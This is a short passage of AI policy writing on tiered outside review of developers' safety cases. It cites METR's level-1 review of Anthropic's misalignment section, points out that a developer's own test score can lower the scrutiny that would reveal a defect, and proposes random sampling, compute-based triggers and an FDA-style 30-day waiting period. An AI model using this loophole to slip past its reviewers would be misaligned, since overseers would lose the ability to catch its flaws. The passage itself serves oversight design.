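Reviewers who work at level 1 should not give assurance at level 3. METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment section, for example, was at level 1.

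In a scheme like this, the developer's own score determines how closely reviewers check it, so a defect that lowers the score also reduces the scrutiny that might reveal the defect. To reduce this risk, the regulator could send a random sample of low-scoring models to level 2, or use a trigger that does not depend on test scores, such as the computing power used in training.

The highest level could also include a waiting period. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people files its plans with the FDA and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. An AI developer could file its safety case in the same way. METR typically needs at least one to two weeks just to measure a single model's time horizon, so 30 days would be short, and the regulator would have to start work before the developer filed.
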